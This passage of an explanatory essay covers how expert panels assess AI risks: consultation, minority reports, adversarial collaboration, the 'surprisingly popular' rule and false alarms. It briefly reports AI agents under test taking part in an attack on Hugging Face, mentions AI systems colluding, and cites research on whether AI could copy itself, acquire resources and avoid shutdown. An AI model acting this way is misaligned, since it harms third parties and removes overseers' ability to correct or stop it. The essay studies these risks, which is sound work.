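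AI developers benefit from low estimates of risk, and researchers whose grants depend on a danger benefit from high ones. Excluding everyone with a stake in the outcome would remove most people who know how the systems work. It is more practical to publish the results separately for people with and without a stake, and to investigate when the two groups differ.

Consultation can fail even if the right people attend and speak freely. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, ranked forms of public participation as rungs on a ladder. She placed consultation in the middle, among the rungs she labelled "tokenism", because consulting people does not assure them that anyone will act on what they say. An organiser can record a risk that participants raise and still release the product unchanged.

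Some evidence suggests that officials listen selectively. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 American regulations with the final rules, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the rules. Businesses may have sent better evidence, so the result doesn't prove favouritism. The chatbot's maker could guard against empty consultation by publishing, for each risk that users raised, what it changed or why it changed nothing. Outsiders could then see whether users' concerns ever led to changes.

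### The warning and the break-in

Agreement also takes time, because evidence of a new harm tends to reach specialists first. Suppose the psychiatrist is convinced today, and one more of the nine assessors is convinced every six months. The panel will reach a majority in two years. In the meantime, ten million people will have used the app, and some of the damage may be permanent.

Multi-agent risks, one of the 24 entries in the 2025 expert panel, may have deserved earlier attention. They included conflict or collusion between AI systems, failures that spread from one system to another, and new security weaknesses. Although 109 experts claimed expertise in this entry, it was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns. But the trade site IDM quotes a panel member who criticised researchers for pushing ahead with multi-agent systems while ignoring transparency,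 and who raised the prospect of such systems spreading across the world.

The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an article about the panel's five most severe risks, mentioned the breach as adding to the debate about what can go wrong.

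A single break-in is weak evidence that the panel ranked multi-agent risks too low. The experts rated the chance of harm up to 2030, so the low rank could still turn out to be correct. They also rated severity, and the break-in was far from a catastrophe on their scale. Someone could also reasonably classify the incident under "dangerous capabilities", which the panel ranked first.

Chance alone could also produce such a case. If each of the 24 risks were equally likely to cause the year's most striking incident, the chance that the cause was not among any five chosen beforehand would be 79 per cent (19 / 24). A fair test would be to decide in advance how to classify incidents, count them for several years and compare the totals with the ranking.

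The incident is better evidence about timing. Seven months passed between the experts' last answers and publication, which is quick for a study of this size, but the technology changes within months. An organiser could shorten the delay by publishing severe warnings as soon as they arrive, marked as unreviewed, and publishing the ranking later.

### Acting without a majority

The most direct remedy is to let the severity of a risk decide how many assessors must support a response. An organiser should act if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, that is, if

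*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the risk is real, *B* is the harm that the action would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the action. Suppose that acting on the psychiatrist's warning would prevent $10 million of harm. A study of patients' records costs $500,000, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 5 per cent. A lone flag from an unknown assessor (18.5 per cent) is enough, but a lone flag from a known generalist (2 per cent) isn't. If postponing the release costs $6 million, the probability has to exceed 60 per cent, and only the psychiatrist's own flag justifies it.

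This is better than a fixed majority when the organiser has rough figures for all three quantities. But an assessor can force action by claiming enormous harm. If someone says the chatbot might kill a billion people, even a probability of one in a million seems to justify almost any expense. The organiser should therefore ask the assessor to explain step by step how the harm would happen, and have someone else estimate its size.

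Publishing a minority report is easier and commits nobody to act. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and he added an appendix of his own observations to its report. He had found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 110 more shuttle missions and lost one more shuttle, which fits the engineers' figure far better.

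Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report is famous partly because events supported it, while many mistaken minority reports have been forgotten. Still, readers can only learn from a dissent that somebody wrote down. Dissenters should name their evidence and the observation that would prove them wrong. The majority should have to answer in writing, because otherwise it can leave a warning in the minority report and ignore it.

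Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2025 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results of the main attempt at this for AI, the eight-week debate that left the worried participants and the sceptics far apart. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the danger AI poses before 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to a question like this would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

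The project did show that the groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come, which a simple vote on whether AI is dangerous would have hidden. Adversarial collaboration has a poor record so far of producing agreement, but it is more promising as a way to find out what to measure, if the assessors can commit eight weeks.

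A less demanding method asks people for their own answer and for what they expect others to answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. They asked, for example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and assume that everyone agrees. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule produced about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

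Suppose 12 of the chatbot's 40 assessors (30 per cent) say yes, users will grieve if the company shuts the app down. These 12 predict that 20 per cent of the panel will say yes, and the other 28 predict 10 per cent. The average prediction is 13 per cent, which is below the actual 30 per cent, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and wins, although 70 per cent voted against it.

The rule would help the lone psychiatrist less. In a panel of nine, one flag is 11 per cent of the votes. If everyone predicted that 5 per cent would flag the entry, any single flag would be surprisingly popular, even one that a generalist raised by accident. The rule also works only if a minority know something that the majority doesn't and realise this. A small group with a shared delusion can look the same. Prelec and colleagues tested questions with known answers, so for unprecedented risks a surprisingly popular answer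 is only a reason to ask the minority for its evidence.

### The cost of false alarms

All of these remedies give more weight to minorities of assessors, and most minorities are wrong about something. Suppose the organiser investigates every entry that anyone on the psychiatrist's panel flags. On a list of 100 entries, 10 of them real risks, the panel would flag about 9 real risks and 31 false ones. The psychiatrist alone would flag 8 real risks and 2 false ones. Investigating everything the panel flags therefore finds one more real risk, on average, but requires about 30 more investigations.

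Larger panels make this much worse. If 40 generalists each flagged 5 per cent of the entries at random, 87 per cent of the false risks would receive at least one flag, and with 272 generalists, practically all of them would. Even unusual warnings then become routine, and people stop paying attention. Hospitals have this problem with alarms on patient monitors. In a 2013 review, Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported that between 72 and 99 per cent of clinical alarms were false, and that nurses who hear too many of them may respond late or switch them off.

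A majority rule can reduce false alarms, as opponents of lone warnings argue, but not dependably. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), a majority vote of six language models raised fewer false alarms than the average model did alone, but this protection failed when a shared influence pushed them all towards caution.

An organiser can limit the number of investigations without returning to a majority vote. Each assessor could be allowed to request two investigations a year into any risk, whatever the others think. The chatbot's nine assessors could then force at most 18 investigations a year, and the psychiatrist would probably use hers on delusions rather than a vague worry about privacy. The organiser could also record how each investigation turned out. After a few years, the organiser could use these records to estimate the psychiatrist's false-alarm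 rate instead of assuming it, at least for harms that an investigation can confirm. Assessors whose warnings had repeatedly turned out to be false alarms could lose the right to request more investigations.
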